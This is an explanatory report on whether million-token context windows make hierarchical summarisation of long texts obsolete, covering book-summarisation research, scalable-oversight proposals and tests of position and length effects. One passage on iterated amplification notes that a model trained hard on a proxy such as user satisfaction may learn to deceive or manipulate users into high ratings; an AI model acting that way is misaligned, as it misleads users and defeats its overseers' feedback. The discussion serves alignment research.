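# Whether long-context language models make hierarchical evidence decomposition unnecessary

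## How can a language model read a very large body of text?

Hierarchical evidence decomposition is a method for processing a text that is too long for a language model to read at once. Software cuts the text into pieces, the model summarises each piece or answers a question about it, and further rounds combine the partial results, a few at a time, until one result remains. For several years developers had little choice but to split long texts, because a novel was many times longer than the longest input a model could accept. Many models now accept a whole novel, or several, at once, which raises the question of whether splitting the text is still useful.

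Language models read and write in tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word or part of a long one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. A call is a single request in which the model receives text and writes a reply, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in one call. Google's *Long context* compares the window to a person's short-term memory. The model carries nothing from one call to the next unless software puts that material into the next input. Most of the differences between the procedures below come from this.

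The tasks considered here are summarising and answering questions. The source may be one long book or a collection of shorter documents. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) used three datasets, which averaged between 76 and 186 documents per summary. In one, drawn from Wikipedia's portal for current events, many articles repeat the same news and the target summary is 34 words long. In another, the summary has to gather background from the whole course of a news event. Some questions, such as the date of one letter, can be answered from a single passage. Others are aggregation tasks, whose answer depends on most of the input, such as counting how many of 5,000 customer complaints mention the same fault.

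### Five procedures

Single-pass reading is the simplest method. The user puts the whole text and the instruction into one call and takes the reply as the final answer. Researchers also call this the full-context or full-text method.

Hierarchical merging goes back to a 2021 project in which Wu and colleagues trained the model GPT-3 to summarise books piece by piece. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, did the same with written instructions alone and no extra training:

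1. Cut the text into chunks that do not overlap, each ending at the end of a sentence.
2. Summarise every chunk in a call of its own.
3. Merge neighbouring summaries, two at a time, into one. The instruction for a merge can also include summaries that earlier merges produced, as context.
4. Repeat the merging until one summary is left.

Incremental updating uses the same chunks but takes them in order:

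1. Summarise the first chunk.
2. Give the model this running summary and the next chunk, and ask for a revised summary.
3. If the revised summary is over the length limit, make an extra call to compress it.
4. Continue to the last chunk.

Programmers may know these two procedures as "map-reduce" and "refine", their names in the software library LangChain. Both also work on collections of documents. Pratapa and Mitamura treated each document as a chunk.

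Retrieval selects relevant passages before the language model reads anything. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and software ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. The top-ranked passages then go to the language model in one call. Pratapa and Mitamura selected up to 32,000 tokens of documents this way and kept them in their original order. Retrieval suits question answering better than summarization. When a task had no question, they ranked the documents against the sentence "Generate a summary of the document", which provides very little basis for ranking.

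The last option is a harness, which is software around a model that lets it search, slice and process a text over many calls. In a harness the model decides what to open next, whereas the other four procedures have fixed steps. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes several building blocks, including subagents (copies of a model that work on parts of a task in parallel) and compaction, which shortens the material accumulated in the context window. A harness can also give the model files for notes. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its output by using its own notes. Some harnesses also let a model call itself on slices of the text, as recursive language models do.

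### One book, five ways

The books that Chang and colleagues collected averaged 190,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which makes the average book about 475 pages long. Split into chunks of 4,096 tokens, a book of that length makes 46 full chunks and one shorter one.

| Procedure | Calls | Input of one call | Text missing from that input |
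|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass reading | 1 | All 190,000 tokens | None, if the book fits the window |
| Hierarchical merging | 47 summaries and 46 merges | One chunk, or two summaries | For a chunk, the rest of the book; for a merge, all of the original text |
| Incremental updating | 47 in sequence, plus any compressions | One chunk and a running summary of at most 1,200 tokens | The original wording of earlier chunks, and everything later |
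| Retrieval, with room for 32,000 tokens | 1, after the ranking | The 7 chunks that rank highest | The other 40 chunks |
| Harness | Varies | Whatever the model has opened, and its notes | Whatever it has not opened |

The 46 merges fall into six levels. The first level uses 23 merges to turn 47 summaries into 24, with the leftover summary moving up unchanged. The next five levels use 12, 6, 3, 1 and 1 merges, leaving 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1 summary. The 47 chunk summaries do not depend on one another, so all 47 calls can run at the same time. Updating cannot run in parallel because each step needs the result of the one before.

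Suppose the book is a mystery. In chunk 3, half a sentence mentions that the gardener pockets a brass key. In chunk 41, someone finds the study unlocked and the will gone. A good summary has to connect the two events.

In a single pass, both passages are in the same input, about 156,000 tokens apart. Whether the model connects them depends only on how well it can use an input that long.

Hierarchical merging makes the connection harder to make. The model summarises chunk 3 with no indication that the key will matter, and chunk 41 with no indication that the key exists. If the merging is strictly pairwise, the two branches of the tree meet only at the last merge. The key must therefore be kept through one summary and five earlier merges, and the model is told to shorten the text each time. The extra context that Chang and colleagues allowed in their merging instructions can include the key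 in the later branch sooner, but only if the earlier summaries kept it.

Chang and colleagues turned to incremental updating because, in the first round of merging, the model summarises late chunks without knowing what came before. This is a particular problem for stories that jump in time or between points of view. With updating, the model has a summary of the story so far when it reaches chunk 41, but that summary must have kept the key through the 37 revisions between chunk 3 and chunk 41. If the model drops the key at chunk 10, it can't recover it later, because it never sees the original text of chunk 3 again.

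Retrieval depends on the question. For "How did the thief get into the study?", chunk 41 will probably rank near the top. Chunk 3 mentions a gardener and a key but no study and no theft, so it may well rank too low to be retrieved, and then the model can't read it. A model in a harness could read chunk 41, search the book for "key" and find chunk 3. It would have to think of that search, but it could consult the original text until the end, which merging and updating don't allow.

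### Coverage, coherence and faithfulness

This section compares summarization procedures by the coverage, coherence and faithfulness of the summaries they produce. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that a summary contains. Coherence is how clearly the summary's parts connect for a reader who has not seen the source. Faithfulness is whether the source supports what the summary says.

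A summary can fail on any one of these alone. Suppose this is the entire source: "Ines, the gardener, steals the key to the study. At night she takes the will and burns it. The family blames the butler, who leaves."

- *Ines, the gardener, steals the key to the study and takes the will.* This is true and clear, but the burning of the will and the fate of the butler are missing. It fails on coverage.
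- *The butler leaves. The family blames him. Ines burns it. She takes the will at night. She steals the key to the study. Ines is the gardener.* Each sentence is true of the story and nothing is missing, but the reader has to put the plot together from back to front. It fails on coherence.
- *Ines, the gardener, steals the key to the study. At night she takes the will and burns it. The family blames the butler, who leaves and later sues them.* This is complete and reads well, but the source contains no lawsuit. It fails on faithfulness.

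Judging the three qualities also requires different materials. Judging coherence requires only the summary. Chang and colleagues gave their annotators the summaries without the books and asked them to mark every confusing passage and write down the question it raised. One summary had "a mysterious man" introduce the hero to something called Arrivalism, and the annotator asked who the man was. Judging coverage requires a standard of what is important, typically a summary written by a person. Pratapa and Mitamura used an automatic score that estimates how many small units of content a model's summary shares with such a reference. Judging faithfulness requires the source itself. Chang and colleagues left it out of their formal evaluation because the length of the books posed too many problems for existing methods.

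Coverage and coherence can be hard to tell apart. Chang and colleagues counted it as a coherence error when a summary mentioned a character without explaining him. If the summary had left him out, annotators without the book would have had nothing to mark, however important he was to the plot. A summary can therefore score well on coherence by omitting difficult things, so a coherence score alone is weak evidence that a summary is good.

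### How much fits into one call in late 2026

Chang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 8,000 tokens, and their average book was more than twenty times that length. The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that figure for all four current Claude models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), with replies of up to 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, with at most 922,000 for input. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* cites Google DeepMind's model card as saying that input and output together can reach one million tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026.

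Each of these windows could hold the 190,000-token book about five times. Reading the book once with Fable 5.2 costs $1.52 at Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens, plus the charge for the reply. Developers' advice has changed accordingly. Google Cloud's *Long context* lists older ways to work within a small window, such as dropping old text, replacing it with a summary or using retrieval. It says many of these are still relevant in certain cases, but recommends starting by default with all of the tokens in the window.

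Some bodies of text are still far too large to read in a single pass. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines. Even at five tokens a line, that is 250 million tokens, or 250 full windows of one million tokens each. Text on this scale requires retrieval, a harness or some form of splitting. A window size is also only an upper limit on the input, so researchers have to measure how well a model uses a text that nearly fills its window.

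### Two separate questions

When a text fits in the model's context window, splitting it raises two questions that are easily confused. One is whether the model produces a more complete, coherent or faithful answer when it works through the text in chunks than when it reads the whole text in one pass.

The other is whether the people who rely on the answer need small units to check it. A checkable unit is a claim or an intermediate result, together with its evidence, that is small enough for a person to verify. Hierarchical merging produces such units as a by-product. A person has to read about ten pages to check the summary of one chunk, but may have to read all 475 to check a summary of the whole book that has no pointers into the text. Pratapa and Mitamura cite an estimate of eight to ten hours for reading an average book. However, a person can ask a model that has read everything in one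 pass to name the passages behind each claim, and someone who has checked all 47 chunk summaries has still not checked the 46 merges. So a result on answer quality, in either direction, does not settle whether people need the smaller units.

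## Why were long texts broken into pieces in the first place?

Developers split long texts for two reasons. First, a book did not fit into a model's context window. Second, people had to judge a model's summaries in order to train it, and judging a summary of a book normally means reading the book first. Context windows have since grown several hundredfold, which weakens the first reason but not the second, because people read no faster than before.

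Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had to deal with both a short context window and slow human evaluation. Their GPT-3 models had a window of 2,048 tokens, while their training books averaged over 100,000 words, roughly 65 times what the window could hold. The people they paid to read whole books took more than 12 hours per book. The researchers, who were on OpenAI's alignment team, described their main interest as "scaling human feedback to hard problems", and they chose book summaries as an example of work that takes a person too long to judge.

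### Judging a large task by its parts

The method behind the project came from two proposals of 2018. To train a model, developers need a signal that tells good outputs from bad ones. A program can supply it for the board game Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for photograph labelling in seconds. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, asked where the signal could come from for a task like designing a city's transit system, which is too complex for one person to assess and takes years to show its effects. For such tasks, developers often use something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model trained hard on that measure may learn to deceive or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

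Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the model under training. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask the copies which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Each of these questions can be split again. The person then weighs the answers and decides. As long as this team does at least slightly better than the model alone, its answers are worth training on:

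1. The person answers some questions with the help of the copies, and software records every subquestion and every answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person's part of the work, which is splitting questions and combining answers.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model trains on the results, so that it learns to give in one step an answer that took the team several.

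All four steps run continuously. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Once the model can answer easy questions, the person can use its answers to solve slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next.

Christiano and colleagues also considered questions about a text too long for a person to read, such as a hundred-page design document. The person would look at small parts of the text and keep splitting the question until each subquestion depended on an isolated fact. The method did not require the model to read in pieces. In their experiments, the model under training received the whole context, and only the person's stand-in worked from pieces. They also expected to discard the decomposition after training, and thought the finished model might treat the problem as a whole.

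The evidence for this method came from five puzzles. In one, the model received a rule $\sigma$ for shuffling 64 cards and had to work out where a card starting at position $x$ ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. The problem can be halved because $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$. The position after $2k$ shuffles can be found by asking where the card is after $k$ shuffles, then where a card starting there ends up after $k$ more. Across the five puzzles, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition procedure per puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the decomposing in place of a person, so Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results do not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks.

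Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, applied the same idea to judging rather than answering. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new output, and developers can then train another model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This doesn't work when people can't rate the output in a reasonable time. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on simpler tasks help people rate it. For a fantasy novel, these models summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, and a person uses their reports to rate the novel.

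The scheme assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. The reports must also cover everything that matters, since the model may do anything with an aspect they leave out. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow into larger ones at the next stage, and they stressed that success was not guaranteed.

### A tree of summaries

Wu and colleagues applied hierarchical merging to real books. They split each book into chunks of around 600 tokens, about 200 for an average book, and summarized each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The first round of merging combined 10 to 13 summaries at a time, which left about 20 per book, and later rounds combined up to eight. According to *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling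 692 words, and finally one of 116 words.

As context, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as the window could hold. When it summarised pages 5 and 6, for example, its input included the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues also tried giving it the original text of the preceding pages, but that worked less well because the window was too short for the model to use that text.

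Wu and colleagues hired paid labelers, who wrote summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of the model's own summaries, choosing the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which then scored the summarising model's outputs during reinforcement learning, a method in which a model generates many outputs and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

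Each of these jobs concerned a single node of the tree, meaning one summary and the text it was made from. For the lowest nodes, that text was a page or two of the book. For higher nodes, it was a string of summaries the model had written, and the labelers compared the new summary only with those, not with the book. A higher summary that repeated a mistake from below therefore counted as accurate. The reward for each summary also depended only on its own node. If a chunk summary left out the gardener's brass key, its reward did not fall when the final summary failed to explain the theft.

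Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to use the lower summaries as an aid and to consult the book when something looked confused. They chose the simpler arrangement because the models' context was limited and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

### What the feedback cost

Labelers generally took 10 to 15 minutes to read and summarize a passage anywhere in the tree. A whole book took them more than 12 hours to read and over an hour to summarize. Wu and colleagues concluded that collecting data without the tree would cost over 50 times more per data point. In the time labelers spent on 100,000 summaries and comparisons, they could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

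The factor of 50 assumes one summary for each reading of a book. One reader can write several summaries, which spreads the reading time across them, but Wu and colleagues found it hard in practice to get several distinct summaries from the same person. Comparing summaries should spread the reading time more easily. In their final test, each labeler read a book once and then rated many summaries of it. The saving for comparisons could therefore be well below fiftyfold, though someone still has to spend 12 hours reading each new book.

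Wu and colleagues found that they could cut the cost of human feedback further by collecting it only on the opening of each book. They trained first on the opening chunks, then added the first merge above them, and later sampled from the whole tree. Models trained on just the opening chunks and that one merge summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. They applied what they had learned from the openings to the rest of the book. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why.

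### The test on 40 books

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were published too recently to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, on a scale from 1 to 7, taking length into account. The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

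Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and over 15% scored a 5. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), equates a 6 with the average human-written summary. The model therefore matched a typical person about one time in twenty, and on average its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The model did better on non-fiction than on fiction, and all six non-fiction books in the test were among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

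The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, which labelers had judged against their direct input. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from level to level. A labeler who has read the book can see all of these errors, but one judging a single node can see only those introduced there. This bears on the worry that Leike and colleagues had raised, since good ratings for every part did not add up to a good rating for the whole.

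### What the tree lost

Some errors came from chunks being too small. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model had only the chunk and reported a marriage proposal. A chapter-length chunk would have included the necessary context.

Larger chunks would help less with a theme spread over a whole book. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so none reaches the top of the tree, even though together they may be what the book is about. Wu and colleagues also mention mystery novels, where a clue like the brass key can disappear in the same way.

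In a small experiment, summaries were more likely to contain the answer to a question when the model knew the question in advance. The researchers ran the tree again with a question added to the instruction at every node, so that the model could pick out relevant details from the start. In a sample of 100 questions, the final text contained a correct answer to 29, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries written without the question. But the model had to process the whole book again for each question.

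The summaries also lacked coherence and often read as lists of events. Wu and colleagues thought more training at the top of the tree might fix this, but had found training at higher levels difficult. Labelers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Joining separate summaries probably made this confusion worse.

### The single model they did not train

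Wu and colleagues considered a model that reads a whole book and writes the summary directly. Such a model could learn by distillation, which means imitating the tree's final summary when given the full book, and which corresponds to the last step of iterated amplification. They did not try this because it needed a very large context window, which would have added complexity. It would also have saved little computing, since most of the tree's computing goes into reading the chunks. They could instead have trained the model on people's judgements of whole-book summaries, but having people read whole books was too expensive. They also expected it to be much harder for a model to learn which parts of such a long text mattered for a good summary.

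Meta later did something close to the distillation they had described. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, its engineers extended a model's context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and then needed examples of long documents with good summaries. They found it "largely impractical" to have people write the summaries, because reading such documents is tedious and slow. Instead, an earlier model with the small window summarised each document in chunks and then summarised the summaries. During training, the new model received the full document with an instruction to summarise it. Chunking was now a way to make training data, and the finished model could read the whole document in one call. But the procedure did not help people judge the summaries, and a new model that imitates them can learn their mistakes, including invented events.

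### Which advantages depended on a small window?

Wu and colleagues claimed several advantages for the tree, and a larger window affects them differently. The effect is clearest for length. Because no call had to handle more than a few pages, a model with a window of 2,048 tokens could summarise a book of any size. Anthropic lists million-token windows for its current models, almost 500 times as large, which removes this advantage for a single novel but not for text too long to fit in the new windows. Splitting also made each task easier for the model. It was decisive for GPT-3, which could not have read the book otherwise, but for a model that can, only a direct comparison of the two methods can show whether splitting still helps.

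A tree of summaries helps people trace errors, whatever the size of the model's context window. If the final summary contains a suspicious fact, a person can follow it down the tree to the page it came from. This works best for isolated facts, as Wu and colleagues noted, and less well for statements about the book as a whole. People can also use the tree to do parts of the work themselves, for instance by writing their own final summary from the lower ones. This saves them time however much the model can read.

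The cost of human feedback has become a bigger problem as inputs have grown. *LongRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for long inputs, says human annotation is infeasible at scale for tasks such as research reports whose working record exceeds 10,000 tokens. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, says developers often train on synthetic data because manual annotation is difficult. In both cases, the remedy is to have models do work that people used to do. Human oversight of long texts is therefore still a problem, but splitting the texts is no longer the only response.

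In 2021, both reasons led to chunks of about the same size. A chunk of 600 tokens left room in the context window for earlier summaries, and a labeler could read it in about two and a half minutes. Today a model can take in all of *Pride and Prejudice* at once, but a labeler still needs something short, so the amount the model reads no longer has to match the amount a person checks. A model could summarize a single page for a person to check while the entire novel is in its context window, and it could use the rest of the chapter to work out that the man was asking for a dance.

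## How well do models use everything in a long input?

A model with all of *Pride and Prejudice* in its context window will recognise the invitation to dance only if it uses the rest of the chapter, and models don't always do this. Researchers have found three causes of failure in long inputs, and many tests don't separate them. A position effect is a change in accuracy caused by where the evidence lies in the input. A length effect is a fall in accuracy caused by a longer input, wherever the evidence lies. The third cause is load, the number of items the model must find, compare or combine for a task.

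If a model reading the mystery novel with the brass key notices the key when the gardener pockets it in the first chapter, but misses it when he does so halfway through the book, that is a position effect. If it notices the key in the novel alone, but not after the publisher adds 300 pages of the novelist's letters to the volume, that is a length effect. If it can say who took the key but makes mistakes when asked to list every object that changes hands, the load is too high. Position, length and load usually increase together because a longer text has a longer middle and more items in it, so researchers have to hold two of them constant to measure the third.

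The cause of a failure also affects what a user can do about it. Moving or repeating an important passage can fix a position effect, and deleting irrelevant text can fix a length effect, but neither helps much when a task needs most of the text.

### Position

The position effect is best known as "lost in the middle", after the 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* by Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of short documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and lowest in between, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U. With the document in the middle, GPT-3.5 could do worse than with no documents.

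One proposed cause is the way models divide their attention. To produce a token, a model assigns weights to all the tokens before it, and the weights add up to 1. As Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind put it, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model* (2025), more attention for one token inevitably means less for others. If the relevant token's score is higher by $s$ than the score of each of $n$ other tokens, its weight is

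$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

With $s = 10$, the relevant token gets about 69% of the weight among 10,000 others but only 2% among a million. Real models are less fragile, since they compute many sets of weights in parallel and training can widen the gap in scores. The formula also has no term for position, so it explains an effect of length better than a U-shaped effect of position.

Researchers try to explain the U-shaped pattern by the order of the tokens. Many models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each token's vector by an angle that grows with its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, which tends to favour recent text. The opening has a different advantage because every later token can draw on it. Text in the middle has less of either advantage. Models are also trained less on linking passages tens of thousands of tokens apart,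 because few training texts require it.

If lack of practice is part of the cause, more training on long texts should make the dip smaller. Liang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) by training Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model on another 200 billion tokens, three quarters of them from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. At intervals, they hid a sentence at different depths of an input and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer to a question about it. Early in training, this probability was lowest when the sentence lay 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The dip shrank as training went on, so later models need not have the dip that Liu and colleagues found in the models of 2023.

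Tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether models' performance depends on where information appears in a long input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found very large position effects in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The surrounding text was either other maths problems with worked solutions, the same problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models from five providers, with 50 problems for each combination.

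MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, but only 8% of those placed in the middle. When the surrounding text was unanswered problems, its accuracy was 94 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose, its accuracy was 2 points higher in the middle. Models often failed in the middle because they solved the wrong problem. Across the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle were correct answers to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end.

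Zhang and colleagues then left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. With 8,000 tokens of input, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle worked less reliably. It raised MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, but Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, stayed at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored accuracy for only two of the four models tested and left the others 10 and 12 points short. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the copy as a fix or as proof of a cause, because it makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more prominent at once.

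Newer models did better only among worked solutions at 64,000 tokens. There, three of the four newest models in the study were within 4 points of their accuracy at the end, and the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points where its predecessor had lost 88. Among unanswered problems, all four still lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the length. With 50 problems per condition, a score can be off by up to 14 points either way, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are far too large to be chance.

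Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found no dip. They filled a prompt with facts about how strongly drugs act on particular proteins, including many near-duplicates that differed only in the protein and the number, and asked for individual values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with 10 to 7,000 facts in the prompt, even though the largest set took up 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, likewise found that position made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

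The tests differ in what was placed in the middle of the input. Zahn and Chana moved the evidence, and each question named a drug and a protein that together matched one fact. Zhang and colleagues moved the task itself and, in two of their three conditions, surrounded it with text that looked just like a task. Even a careful person given a long list of unanswered maths problems might assume that the last one was the one to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they measured may be distraction by similar questions.

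People who ask a model about a novel normally put the question before or after the book, so the condition with unrelated prose is the closest to single-pass reading. In that condition, position made almost no difference at 8,000 tokens, and three of the five models stayed within 4 points at every length. Qwen 2.5-7B was the clearest exception, losing about 30 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Results also varied by model in Zahn and Chana's test. GPT-4o fell to 0% with 3,000 facts in the prompt, so the tidy format of the facts can't fully explain Claude's perfect score.

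A capable recent model probably has no serious trouble finding a distinctive fact in the middle of a book. It is more likely to miss an important instruction in a collection of emails or forms, where dozens of others may resemble it. A model can also leave an event in the middle of a book out of a summary, even if it is able to find that event.

### Length

To measure how input length affects a model, researchers have to rule out that it failed to find the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues did this more strictly than earlier work. They took short problems in maths, general knowledge and programming, plus a simple exercise in adding up three of 50 listed numbers. They split each problem into evidence and question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between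 with essays by Paul Graham.

In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. Across models and tasks, they report losses of 13.9% to 85%.

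The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Most of the losses shrank but did not disappear. In one example, the problem gave $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, and asked for $x_3$. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that $x_2$ was 100, then answered that it could not find $x_3$ because the value of $x_2$ was missing. When the spaces came before the evidence, leaving it right next to the question at the end, scores still fell by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for the similar-sized Mistral 7B.

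Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model then processed the same words as in the short version, but the question was 30,000 positions further from the evidence.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
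| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The distance between the evidence and the question is the likely cause of the losses in this table. Thinly spread attention can't explain them, because the filler received no attention. Du and colleagues connect the effect of distance with a bias that models acquire in training, where some distances are much more common than others. But distance can't explain the losses when the evidence and question were next to each other after the spaces, so at least two mechanisms are probably at work.

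The evidence is weaker for the larger models. Du and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 with blank spaces only, and did not check whether they could recite the input because they sometimes refused to recite long inputs. GPT-4o lost 7 points in school maths and 1 point in general knowledge at 30,000 spaces. Gemini 2.0 improved in school maths. Claude lost 67.6 points in general knowledge, a drop so much larger than the others that something besides length may have caused it. The results table also gives identical figures for Claude on the number exercise and on programming, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

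Du and colleagues also tried a remedy, a small decomposition in which the model reads in one call and solves in another. It first recites everything in the long input that is relevant to the question, then receives only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's score in school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without filler. They also tried the remedy with GPT-4o on RULER, a set of test tasks that researchers can generate at any length. On one set of questions about a collection of documents, the gain was 4 points at 32,000 tokens and 2.2 points at 128,000. On an easier set, there was no gain at 128,000. The remedy fails if the model leaves something relevant out of its recitation.

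A 2025 report on 18 models by the database company Chroma popularised the term "context rot" for the decline in accuracy as inputs grow. The term has since acquired other meanings. Zhang and colleagues use it for their position tests, and Zahn and Chana for the loss of facts when software summarises a long conversation to save space.

In June 2025, models differed widely in how well they handled long inputs. The Decoder reported that in a test on long stories that month, OpenAI's o3 kept up with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 128,000 tokens but dropped sharply at 192,000, just short of its 200,000-token limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%.

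Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, measured length effects in newer models by shortening the input instead of padding it. Many researchers had done this by cutting out the middle, which often removes the answer. In BABILong, one of the tests Arjmandi used, models answer questions such as where an object is, based on simple statements about people, places and objects scattered through passages from books. When he cut the middle out of these inputs and kept a quarter of the text, fewer than 1% of them still contained all the statements, and every model did much worse. He then repeated the test with a program that deleted only the book passages.

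| Model | BABILong score with the full text | Score with a quarter of the text and all the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.933 | 0.950 |

Shortening the input helped the two weaker models and made no difference to the two stronger ones. Arjmandi attributes the flat results to the stronger models already being at their ceiling. That fits GPT-5.5 better than Opus 4.7, which got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. With 32,000 tokens of text, Opus correctly answered at least 19 of 20 questions that depended on one statement. On questions that depended on two statements, it correctly answered 18 of 20 without any filler but only 7 or 8 of 20 with 32,000 tokens of text. Cutting that text to a quarter of its length left its score at 7.

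Twenty questions is a small sample, and Opus was limited to 256 tokens per answer while GPT-5.5 could use 2,048. Still, the results suggest that filler did little harm to Opus when it had to find one thing but a lot when it had to connect two. They also suggest that a modest amount of filler is enough to cause this harm. If so, cutting a text from 32,000 tokens to 8,000 would not help, because enough filler would remain.

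Removing irrelevant text can also lower a model's score. In the MRCR test, a user makes the same request several times during a long conversation, such as for a poem on one subject, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.112 lower after Arjmandi deleted most of the other exchanges. He suspects the model had been using the surrounding conversation to find its place.

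Half of the BABILong inputs were shorter than about 7,000 tokens, and the longest inputs in any of Arjmandi's tests were around 180,000 tokens, so his results don't settle how the strongest models behave near a million tokens. Within the range he tested, the results give little support to the idea that length alone still makes the best models much worse at finding a single fact.

### Load

The best-known long-context test, needle-in-a-haystack, is also one of the least demanding. The model has to answer a question about one out-of-place sentence in a long text, such as a tip to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and can ignore everything else once it finds that sentence. Such a test quickly stops being informative. Liang and colleagues found that Hunyuan-A13B reached a constant 100% after 50 billion tokens of extra training, but the probability it gave to the correct answer kept improving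 until 150 billion. That probability was also a better guide than the needle score to the model's performance on harder tests.

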